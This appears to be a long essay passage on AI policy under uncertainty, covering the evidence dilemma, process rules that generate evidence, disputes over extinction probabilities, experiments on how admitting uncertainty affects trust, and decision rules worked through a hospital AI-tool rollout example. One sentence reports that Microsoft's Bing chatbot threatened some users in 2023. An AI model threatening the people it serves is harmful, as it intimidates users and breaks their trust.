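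How often a forecast needs revising depends on how fast the evidence changes. The panel's forecast for hard programming problems was out of date within weeks, and its spring forecast for the length of software tasks had nearly come true before the survey closed. An annual review would therefore be too slow for plans that depend on what the best models can do, but it may be enough for forecasts of employment in a profession, which changes more slowly. Claims are also easier to revise when they include their date and conditions. METR's finding that experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025 took 19% longer is still true, but the broader claim that AI slows programmers down probably stopped being true within a year.

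## Whether admitting uncertainty helps or hinders good policy

AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of their effects. A government that acts too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The dilemma is sharper for risks that depend on what future systems will be able to do. For these, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, whereas there is now solid evidence about other harms, such as those from AI-generated media. They recommend no particular policy, and the people who helped to write their report don't agree on one. Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who all belonged to the writing group, have published conflicting views on how much evidence a government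 needs before it acts.

The argument for acting on incomplete evidence, while admitting that it is incomplete, rests on three claims:

- Evidence of serious harm may arrive only after a government has to decide.
- Waiting is also a decision, and it has costs.
- Some measures are worth having on most views of how AI will develop.

All three are often true, but none of them shows that a particular rule is a good idea.

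### Evidence that arrives after the decision

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. But the record was very weak evidence of safety. By the arithmetic used for clean tests of an AI model, nine successes in a row leave open a failure rate of up to 28%.

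Sometimes people find evidence only because they took a prediction seriously. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. If governments had refused to fund research until there was proof of damage, the proof would have come later.

The main objection is that early rules can be bad and hard to get rid of. Companies spend money to comply, agencies hire staff to enforce the rules, and both may then resist change. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements have come increasingly from work done after the initial training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. A permanent threshold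 for training would have missed some of that progress. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until agencies can evaluate the systems themselves.

Whether to act early depends on how easily a government can repeal a bad rule, and on whether it will learn anything by waiting. Suppose a proposed rule has a 50% chance of being good. A good rule brings 10 units of benefit a year, and a bad one does 15 units of harm. The table shows the results over ten years.

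| Policy | If the rule is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it with no way to repeal it | +100 | −150 | −25 |
| Adopt it, and repeal it after two years if it is bad | +100 | −30 | +35 |
| Wait two years for evidence, then adopt it only if it is good | +80 | 0 | +40 |
| Wait, but no evidence comes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best here, by a small margin, if the evidence will arrive whether or not the government adopts the rule. If the government can only learn whether the rule works by trying it, it should adopt the rule and keep the power to repeal it. Waiting also loses its advantage if the first two years matter more than the rest. If a good rule would bring 20 units a year in that period instead of 10, adopting it with the option of repeal averages 45 units, while waiting still averages 40.

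### Precaution on both sides

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should prevent an activity that might cause serious harm even if nobody has proved that it will. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. Under the principle, the regulator can therefore neither approve the drug nor refuse it. Sunstein thought that people don't notice the contradiction because they pay attention to only one of the risks.

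Many AI policies consider the harm that one choice could cause but not the harm that the alternative could cause. Waymo's driverless taxis had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, so a city that had kept them off the road until the company proved that they also caused fewer deaths would probably have had more injuries. Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake by counting the drawbacks of rules and leaving out the harm those rules might prevent.

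Sunstein's objection defeats the claim that uncertainty alone is a reason to restrict something. The same reasoning applies to inaction, since waiting can also do harm. Sunstein himself defended a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which belongs with the formal rules for such choices. For ordinary risks, a regulator has to compare the harms of restricting and of not restricting, even if the estimates of both are poor.

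### Measures that help in most futures

Because some attempts to prevent harm will fail, Bengio and colleagues recommend attending to resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Their examples are stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict which catastrophe will happen.

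Resilience still costs money, and whether it is worth paying for depends on roughly how likely a failure is. Suppose a hospital pays 1 unit a year to keep its staff able to work without an AI tool, and that this would save 50 units if the tool failed. The training is worthwhile if the chance of failure in a given year is above 2%. Such measures are attractive because people who put the chance at 3% and at 40% can both support them without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 0.5% would reasonably object to paying.

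People also disagree about what makes a society resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting who can have powerful AI makes society more fragile, because it concentrates the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone. Others would restrict the release of downloadable models, arguing that nobody can recall them and users can easily remove their safeguards. Both sides could say they favour resilience and still disagree about whether to release a particular model. People agree more on measures such as backing up hospital records or fixing known software flaws, which don't depend on who controls AI.

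### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued the same year that policymakers should hold the evidence for a risk to a high standard before making a strong commitment.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased by who produces it and what is easy to study. For example, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers couldn't learn from the mistake. Researchers can also easily test whether a model makes openly offensive statements, but not whether it is subtly less favourable to some groups. The effect of millions of conversations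 on a society is even harder to measure.

Companies even have a reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Under those conditions, a government that waits for evidence may never get any, as in the last row of the table.

Their answer is to distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. For a process rule they think it is a reason to go ahead, because such rules can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including:

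- registering the most advanced models with the government
- having independent experts assess the risks
- monitoring models after release and reporting serious incidents
- protecting employees who report violations

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for studying AI. California moved in this direction later in 2025, when Newsom signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

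One objection is that the paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that it is much lighter than a ban would be, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of the hardest parts, such as risk assessments. Their reply is convincing for registration, which might take a company a few days, but less so for independent assessments. Those need scarce experts and access to confidential systems, and would burden a small developer more than Google.

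The other objection is that information gathered now will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people. That is partly fair, but reports can also mislead. A regulator who receives a hundred incident reports from a careful company and none from a careless one could easily punish the wrong company. The paper also doesn't measure how much useful evidence information-gathering rules produce, so a government that adopts them should check whether anyone uses the reports.

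### Harms that nobody can list in advance

Most AI regulation asks companies to identify risks, estimate them and reduce them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Howell (2024) argues that this approach doesn't suit generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The approach worked for older software because engineers could specify what the software would do. A generative model has endless uses, the people around it also behave in ways that are hard to predict, and no procedure can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Howell recommends accepting that some harm is inevitable while society learns, writing rules for particular uses instead of for AI in general, and relying on redress and insurance when something goes wrong.

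The argument holds for unforeseeable harms, but many harms from AI are foreseeable, such as a gun detector raising false alarms or facial recognition picking out innocent lookalikes. Ordinary risk management can reduce these harms, and monitoring and shutdown plans can limit even harms that nobody predicted.

The uncertainty that Howell describes also makes insurance difficult. Without records of similar cases, an insurer has to guess at the premium or refuse to cover the risk. Compensation works reasonably well for a patient who loses money through a billing error, but badly for one who dies. A disaster might also cost more than the developer and its insurer could pay. Howell's approach therefore works best for limited, repairable harms in familiar settings.

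Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, also objects to risk management but draws a different conclusion. Of 35 documents on AI principles and a few more recent ones, nearly a third made risk central, and none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. Budish thinks that putting numbers on AI's risks creates false certainty, because many of the worst risks involve fairness or rights, and people disagree about what those require. Budish wants the people affected to discuss which risks are acceptable, but admits that this would make the rules less predictable. A hospital could then follow the rules in good faith and still not know whether it had complied. Institutions can also combine numbers with discussion. For example, a hospital can count how many sepsis cases a tool misses, then ask patients and nurses whether that number is acceptable.

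### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Disagreement over numerical probabilities is strongest when the feared harm is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reissued a 2024 essay because these probabilities had become more prominent in public debate without becoming more rigorous. They object that a figure such as 10% looks like the output of a tested method when it is only a guess. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

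A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases. For extinction through AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can help with asteroids, because physics lets astronomers calculate their paths, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term catastrophe.

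Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a legitimate government must give people a justification when it limits their freedom. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk would not be enough to justify stopping companies from publishing their models.

The best reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. A minister who ignores the risk is treating it as negligible, and can't justify that with past cases or a theory either. Words can also hide large disagreements, since one person may use "a real possibility" for 1% and another for 30%. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar case for numbers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10, and warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

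Even very rough numbers can show whether a disagreement matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert on AI put it at 3%. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would cut the risk by a tenth. It is worth having if

0.1 × chance of extinction × harm > 1.

If a government considers extinction 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the safeguard, the left side is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 30 for the experts, so both should support it. If extinction is only 50 times as bad, both should oppose it. At 1,000 times they disagree, because the left side is 0.38 for the superforecasters and 3 for the experts.

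But the calculation also assumes that the safeguard cuts the risk by a tenth, and nobody has measured that. For some measures, people disagree about whether they would raise or lower the risk. Restricting downloadable models might keep them from terrorists, but it might also keep them from researchers who would have found their flaws. When the harm is as large as extinction, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any measure that helps, so whether a measure would help is usually a more important question than whether the probability is 3% or 10%.

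Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no government should base a costly restriction on one person's figure. But governments can still use the estimates by publishing the range, saying who gave each figure and why, and showing whether different figures within it would change the decision. How much justification is needed should also depend on the policy. Requiring a company to report a serious incident needs much less than forbidding it to release a model.

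### Honest doubt and tactical doubt

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these statements, without naming the speakers, beside part of a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They ask readers to guess which of the three is about AI, and it is hard to tell.

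The similarity shows that people can use the same words to delay almost any regulation, but not that the people who use them about AI are wrong or dishonest. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so a demand for more evidence ignored the evidence that existed. The evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties was much thinner in 2024.

The climate case is less simple than the tobacco one. In 1990 the United Nations' climate panel itself thought it would probably take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally, so Singer could point to real uncertainty. But real uncertainty can still be a poor reason to wait, and in this case the panel was already confident about the basic mechanism and the gases would stay in the air for a long time.

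We can rarely know a speaker's motives, but we can check whether the speaker says what evidence would settle the matter and helps to gather it. An honestly uncertain company would admit that it doesn't know whether its model helps novices to make weapons, describe the experiments that could settle the question, and let independent researchers run them. It would not call the risk unproven while keeping the relevant data secret. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped to run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company, concluded that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". That goes too far, because demanding a specific, feasible study can help to get things done.

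The article by Bommasani and his co-authors gets a mixed result on this test. The incident reporting and registry they call for would help to gather evidence. But Casper and colleagues complain that their research milestones, such as a classification of AI's risks, are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. Casper and colleagues also object that the article didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. Readers should know about such ties, though an argument can be sound even if its author would profit from it.

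The test also applies to alarming claims. Someone who says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe should be able to say what would lower that estimate. If they treat a failed safety test as proof of danger and a passed one as proof that the model is hiding the danger, no evidence could count against their claim. The test can be unfair to people who honestly don't know what would settle a question. A lobbyist can also partly satisfy it by demanding a study that would take twenty years, so it helps to ask when the evidence could be available as well as what it would be.

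*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper also mentions a study of tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or were not peer reviewed.

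A business that cites little evidence may be describing its own experience rather than spreading doubt. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Their count covers only public submissions, so it leaves out what companies said in private meetings or decided not to disclose.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

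Officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

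Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. The range was 10% to 34%. In a second study, the researchers asked 2,309 people in Britain about current or predicted deaths. The table shows how trust changed compared with a text that mentioned no uncertainty, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

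| | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a vague statement | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | none detected | −0.21 |
| 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | none detected | −0.09 |
| Britain | none detected | −0.25 | none detected | none detected |

A drop of 0.15 is small. If you picked one person who had seen the range and one who hadn't, the person who had seen it would trust the number less about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For a drop of 0.55, the figure is about 65%. Ranges therefore reduce trust very little, and vague statements reduce it more, though they mostly affect trust in the number rather than in the people who produced it.

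The effect was also small outside the laboratory. In October 2019 the BBC News website showed some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered questions about the article, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

These experiments don't quite show that numbers are better than words, because the vague statement gave no idea of how far off the figure might be. It therefore differed from the range in content as well as form. Adding only "estimated" did no harm to trust, but readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain. Even with ranges, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. An official who publishes a very wide range should therefore explain that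 it is wide and what that means for the decision.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect individually. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026) adds that 27 used fictitious texts, and that in 18 the supposedly certain text already contained a hint of doubt, such as "about", which would tend to hide a real difference. But the seven studies without major flaws also showed no overall effect.

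AI may be a harder case than unemployment because the experts disagree. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge had a small positive effect on credibility (0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (0.12). People's earlier beliefs may matter too. They made no difference to how people reacted to uncertainty in the experiment on immigration figures by van der Bles and colleagues. But a later study, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), started from the idea that people dislike hearing doubts about evidence that supports what they already think. If so, it would be hard to please everybody in a debate as divided as the one about AI.

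Telling people about uncertainty can also change what they intend to do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials in which people in Norway and the United States learned how well wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. They were less likely to say they would wear glasses if they were told how uncertain the benefit was. It is sensible to make less effort for a less certain benefit, though an official who wants people to obey might consider this response a failure.

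Charlotte Dries, who led the review of 28 studies, says in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that trust is valuable only when it goes to people who deserve it. Keeping trust high therefore isn't the right goal. If a school district learns that fewer than 1% of its gun alerts justify a call to the police, its staff should trust the next alert less.

### When the evidence changes

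Most of these experiments measured trust straight after people had read a text, before anything could contradict it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, also measured trust after a contradiction. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government official announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the official said the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups initially trusted the official equally. Then they read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it ended 0.34 standard deviations lower among those given the confident version.

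The range of 50% to 70% was also wrong, since it didn't include 40%, so admitting doubt seems to have helped the official even though the amount of doubt was wrong. But in the confident version the official also promised an end to restrictions, while in the other the official only hoped for one, and the broken promise may explain part of the difference.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found a similar effect with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a vaccine had no link with heart inflammation, and later had to admit a link. The authority lost less trust if it had said at the start that it was uncertain, and giving the reason for the uncertainty did no harm.

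Combining these results gives a rough idea of when admitting doubt pays. If it costs c in trust at first and saves 0.34 when new evidence contradicts the claim, it raises trust on average when the chance of a contradiction is above

c ÷ (c + 0.34).

Van der Bles and colleagues estimated that giving a range lowers trust in the source by about 0.03, so a range is worth giving only if the statement has more than an 8% chance of going out of date. A vague statement lowered trust by 0.21, which raises the threshold to 38%, assuming that a vague statement protects trust as well as a range does. The figures come from different experiments about statistics and vaccines, so they could be well off for AI. But statements about what AI can't do are much more than 8% likely to go out of date. AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy lasted only until 1 December.

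### Words with fixed meanings

People differ a lot in what they understand by words such as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, deals with this by giving the words fixed meanings. Its guidance for authors, from 2010, includes this scale of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
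| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Somebody who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not, while somebody who has never seen the coin might say the same with very low confidence. When the panel gives a likelihood without a level of confidence, readers can normally assume that confidence is high.

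This would make some official statements about AI clearer. When Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it was "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, he could have meant that the chance was a little below "likely", or that it was likely but he had little evidence. A company might buy better defences if he meant the former, and pay for a test of its own network if he meant the latter.

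A confidence level would also address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because "10%, with very low confidence" doesn't look like the output of a tested method. It might also persuade fewer people, which is appropriate for a guess about extinction. In an earlier experiment by Schneider and colleagues, information about eye protection seemed less trustworthy to people when it came with a note that the evidence was of low quality.

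The likelihood words work badly for grave risks because they describe only the probability of harm, not its severity. On the panel's scale, Ord's 1 in 10 would count as "unlikely", which many people would find reassuring. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% and a risk of one in a billion, although a government might spend heavily to prevent the first and nothing on the second. For risks like these, officials need to print the number next to the word.

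## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Officials sometimes have to decide when nobody can say how likely the harm is. Suppose a health service could introduce an AI tool in all its hospitals at once (full release), start in a tenth of them and widen only if it works well there (staged release), or not use it (withholding). The tool may be sound, or it may have a hidden flaw. The table gives the results in units of benefit to patients.

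| | Tool is sound | Tool has a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −400 |
| Staged release | 70 | −40 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

Staged release brings only 70 if the tool is sound, because most hospitals have to wait for it. If the tool is flawed, staged release does a tenth of the harm, assuming that staff notice the flaw before other hospitals get the tool.

Decision theorists agree that one should drop an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. This eliminates none of the three options here. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that there is then no single best rule for choosing, though several are reasonable. The three best-known rules are expected value, maximin and minimax regret, and they don't all give the same answer here.

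### Expected value

To use expected value, the service weights each result by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. If the chance of a flaw is p, the averages are:

- full release: 100(1 − p) − 400p = 100 − 500p
- staged release: 70(1 − p) − 40p = 70 − 110p
- withholding: 0

Full release is best if p is below 30 ÷ 390, or about 7.7%. Staged release is best from there up to 70 ÷ 110, or about 64%, and withholding is best above that.

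The rule's obvious defect is that it needs a probability, though a rough one may be enough. Someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both choose staged release, but someone who puts it at 5% should not.

The best-known defence of the rule comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event and were maximising an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the most debated condition, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options give the same result when an event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on what they give when it does.

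### Ellsberg's urns

Many people's choices don't meet Savage's conditions. In one example, two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. You name a colour, draw a ball from either urn, and win $100 if the colour matches. Many people would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they have to name.

No probability fits this pattern. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the chance of red from the other urn is below 50%. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think the chance of black from the other urn is below 50% too. The two chances must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%.

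Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, and that their choices follow an orderly rule. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that later experiments found the same preference. If two AI tools were each given a 10% chance of a flaw, a hospital might likewise prefer the one whose figure came from a long record of similar tools to the one whose figure was a guess.

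Bayesians, who think that a rational person should have a probability for everything, reply that you should still use your best estimate. You have no reason to expect more red balls than black, so your estimate for each colour should be 50%, and the urns are equally good. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that if you toss a coin to decide which colour to name, your chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the second urn contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a proof that people who don't maximise expected utility (expected value, with results measured by how much they matter to the chooser) will either choose inconsistently over time or judge options by something other than their consequences.

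The coin toss works because you can bet on either colour. A health service can't do this, since no option yields 400 if the tool is flawed. The service also has no obvious starting estimate, because treating every case as equally likely gives different results depending on how it lists the cases. If it lists "sound" and "flawed", the chance of a flaw is 50% and it should choose staged release. If it lists "sound", "flawed data" and "flawed software", the chance is 67% and it should withhold the tool. The quality of a best estimate therefore depends on the reasons for it.

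A compromise is to use a range of probabilities. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) argues that beliefs can be indeterminate, and so better represented by a set of probabilities than by one number, and that Ellsberg's choices can then be rationally permissible. This view requires giving up the assumption that a rational person can always rank two options. If the service can say only that the chance of a flaw is between 5% and 30%, full release averages between 75 and −50, and staged release between 64.5 and 37. Staged release has the best worst-case average, and a Bayesian who settled on the middle of the range would also choose it.

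### Maximin

Without a range, the service could compare the worst result of each option and pick the option whose worst result is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald studied this rule, maximin, in a 1950 book. The worst results are −400, −40 and 0, so maximin picks withholding, whose worst result is 0.

The rule takes no account of benefits, so it would still pick withholding if a sound tool brought a million units and a flawed one lost only one. It can also leave no room for learning. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) points out that someone who follows maximin may ignore the data altogether, because the worst case may be one in which the data are unrelated to the truth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that choose repeatedly between two options whose odds can change unpredictably.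 The agent that planned for the worst case did better in its worst case than an ordinary learning agent did in its own, but it would not switch to an option that kept giving higher rewards. The paper describes this as correct, because past rewards in that setting needn't predict the next one. A hospital that reasoned this way about every new tool would never adopt one, however many trials went well.

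*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that maximin's choice can also depend on a disaster that the decision hardly affects. Suppose we add a third column to the payoff table, in which another company's system fails and the health service loses about 1,000 units whichever option it chooses. If full release would reduce that loss by one unit, the worst results become −999 for full release and −1,000 for the other two options. Maximin now picks full release, the least cautious option, because its worst result is one unit better.

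Sunstein's narrower precautionary principle, for potential catastrophes, is a restricted form of maximin. He thought that people using it should still consider what they give up. That makes it reasonable when the worst case is ruinous and avoiding it means giving up little. The health service would give up 100 units by withholding a sound tool, and staged release already limits the possible loss to 40. The principle therefore supports withholding the tool only if even a loss of 40 would be intolerable.

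### Minimax regret

Savage thought Wald's rule too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he suggested comparing each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called regret, and the minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 400 | 400 |
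| Staged release | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under this rule, the best choice is staged release. Withholding now leads to regret, because a service that refuses a sound tool loses the 100 units it could have had. The disaster that changed the maximin choice makes almost no difference here, because it adds at most one unit of regret to any option.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends regret because it treats adopting a bad option and rejecting a good one alike, measuring each by the size of the loss. Ordinary statistical tests don't weigh the two errors equally. Many institutions adopt something new only if a trial shows a benefit that is "significant at the 5% level". *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) shows that, in a standard model, this rule is equivalent to giving the regret from wrongly adopting about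 102 times the weight of the regret from wrongly refusing. At the 1% level, it is about 970 times. This imbalance might suit a decision that nobody can reverse, but it is hard to defend for a tool that staff can switch off the same day.

Minimax regret also tends to favour splitting. Suppose the service must decide now, for every hospital, whether to use the tool. If it uses the tool in a share f of them, its regret is 100(1 − f) if the tool is sound and 400f if it is flawed. The worst regret is smallest when these are equal, at f = 20%, where it is 80, compared with 400 for using the tool everywhere and 100 for using it nowhere. Staged release lowers the worst regret to 40, because the service learns from the first hospitals before deciding about the rest.

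The rule's best-known defect is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the vendor wants full release and proposes a more ambitious plan, in which the tool also makes treatment decisions on its own. The vendor says this plan would gain 500 units if the tool is sound and lose 450 if it is flawed.

| | Worst regret before | Worst regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 400 | 400 |
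| Staged release | 40 | 430 |
| Withholding | 100 | 500 |
| Vendor's plan | – | 450 |

The best result with a sound tool is now 500, so staged release falls short of it by 430. Full release now has the smallest maximum regret, although neither its payoffs nor those of staged release have changed. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed alternative can make it the winner. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. The danger is practical, because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start.

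This kind of manipulation has a limit. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every case doesn't change the regret of any existing option. The vendor's plan matters only because of the claim that it could bring 500 units, so the service can ask for evidence of that figure before listing the plan.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of options. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has to choose a single number, such as the share of hospitals that get a tool, the answer usually depends on at most two scenarios, even if the planner lists hundreds. This is also true of maximin. A planner who uses these rules to avoid guessing probabilities may instead be guessing which extreme scenarios to include.

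### What another test is worth

The service could also test the tool further before deciding. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, its best option without a test is staged release, which averages 59 units. With a perfect test, the tool would pass nine times in ten, and the service would release it fully and gain 100. Otherwise the service would withhold the tool and get 0. The average is 90, so the test adds 90 − 59 = 31 units, before subtracting the expense of the test and any losses from delay. Economists call this gain the value of information, and it depends on how sure the service is beforehand.

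| Chance of a flaw | Best average without a test | Average with a perfect test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 (full release) | 99 | 4 |
| 10% | 59 (staged release) | 90 | 31 |
| 50% | 15 (staged release) | 50 | 35 |
| 90% | 0 (withholding) | 10 | 10 |

Misplaced certainty therefore makes testing look like a waste of money. A service that believes the chance of a flaw is 1% or 90%, when the evidence supports 10%, would refuse to pay 20 units for a test worth 31.

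Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and never fails a sound tool. Out of 100 tools with a 10% chance of a flaw, 90 are sound, eight fail the test and two flawed ones pass. Releasing every tool that passes yields an average of (90 × 100 − 2 × 400) ÷ 100 = 82 units, so the test is worth 23 units. A test that catches only 20% of flaws is worth less than 1 unit, because so many flawed tools pass that staged release is still the best choice for those that do.

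Someone who won't give a probability can still work out what a test is worth. After a perfect test, the only regret left is the cost of the test, so a service that uses minimax regret should pay up to 40 for one.

### When staged release loses its advantage

The case for staged release depends on staff noticing a flaw while the tool is still in a tenth of the hospitals. Let d be the chance that they do. If they miss the flaw, the service widens the release and suffers the full loss of 400. The average result with a flawed tool is then

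−40d − 400(1 − d) = −400 + 360d.

The table shows how the choice changes, with a 10% chance of a flaw for the expected values.

| Chance of noticing the flaw in time | Average result of staged release | Highest expected value | Worst regret of staged release | Smallest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | Staged release | 40 | Staged release |
| 90% | 55 | Staged release | 76 | Staged release |
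| 80% | 52 | Staged release | 112 | Withholding |
| 50% | 41 | Full release | 220 | Withholding |
| 0% | 23 | Full release | 400 | Withholding |

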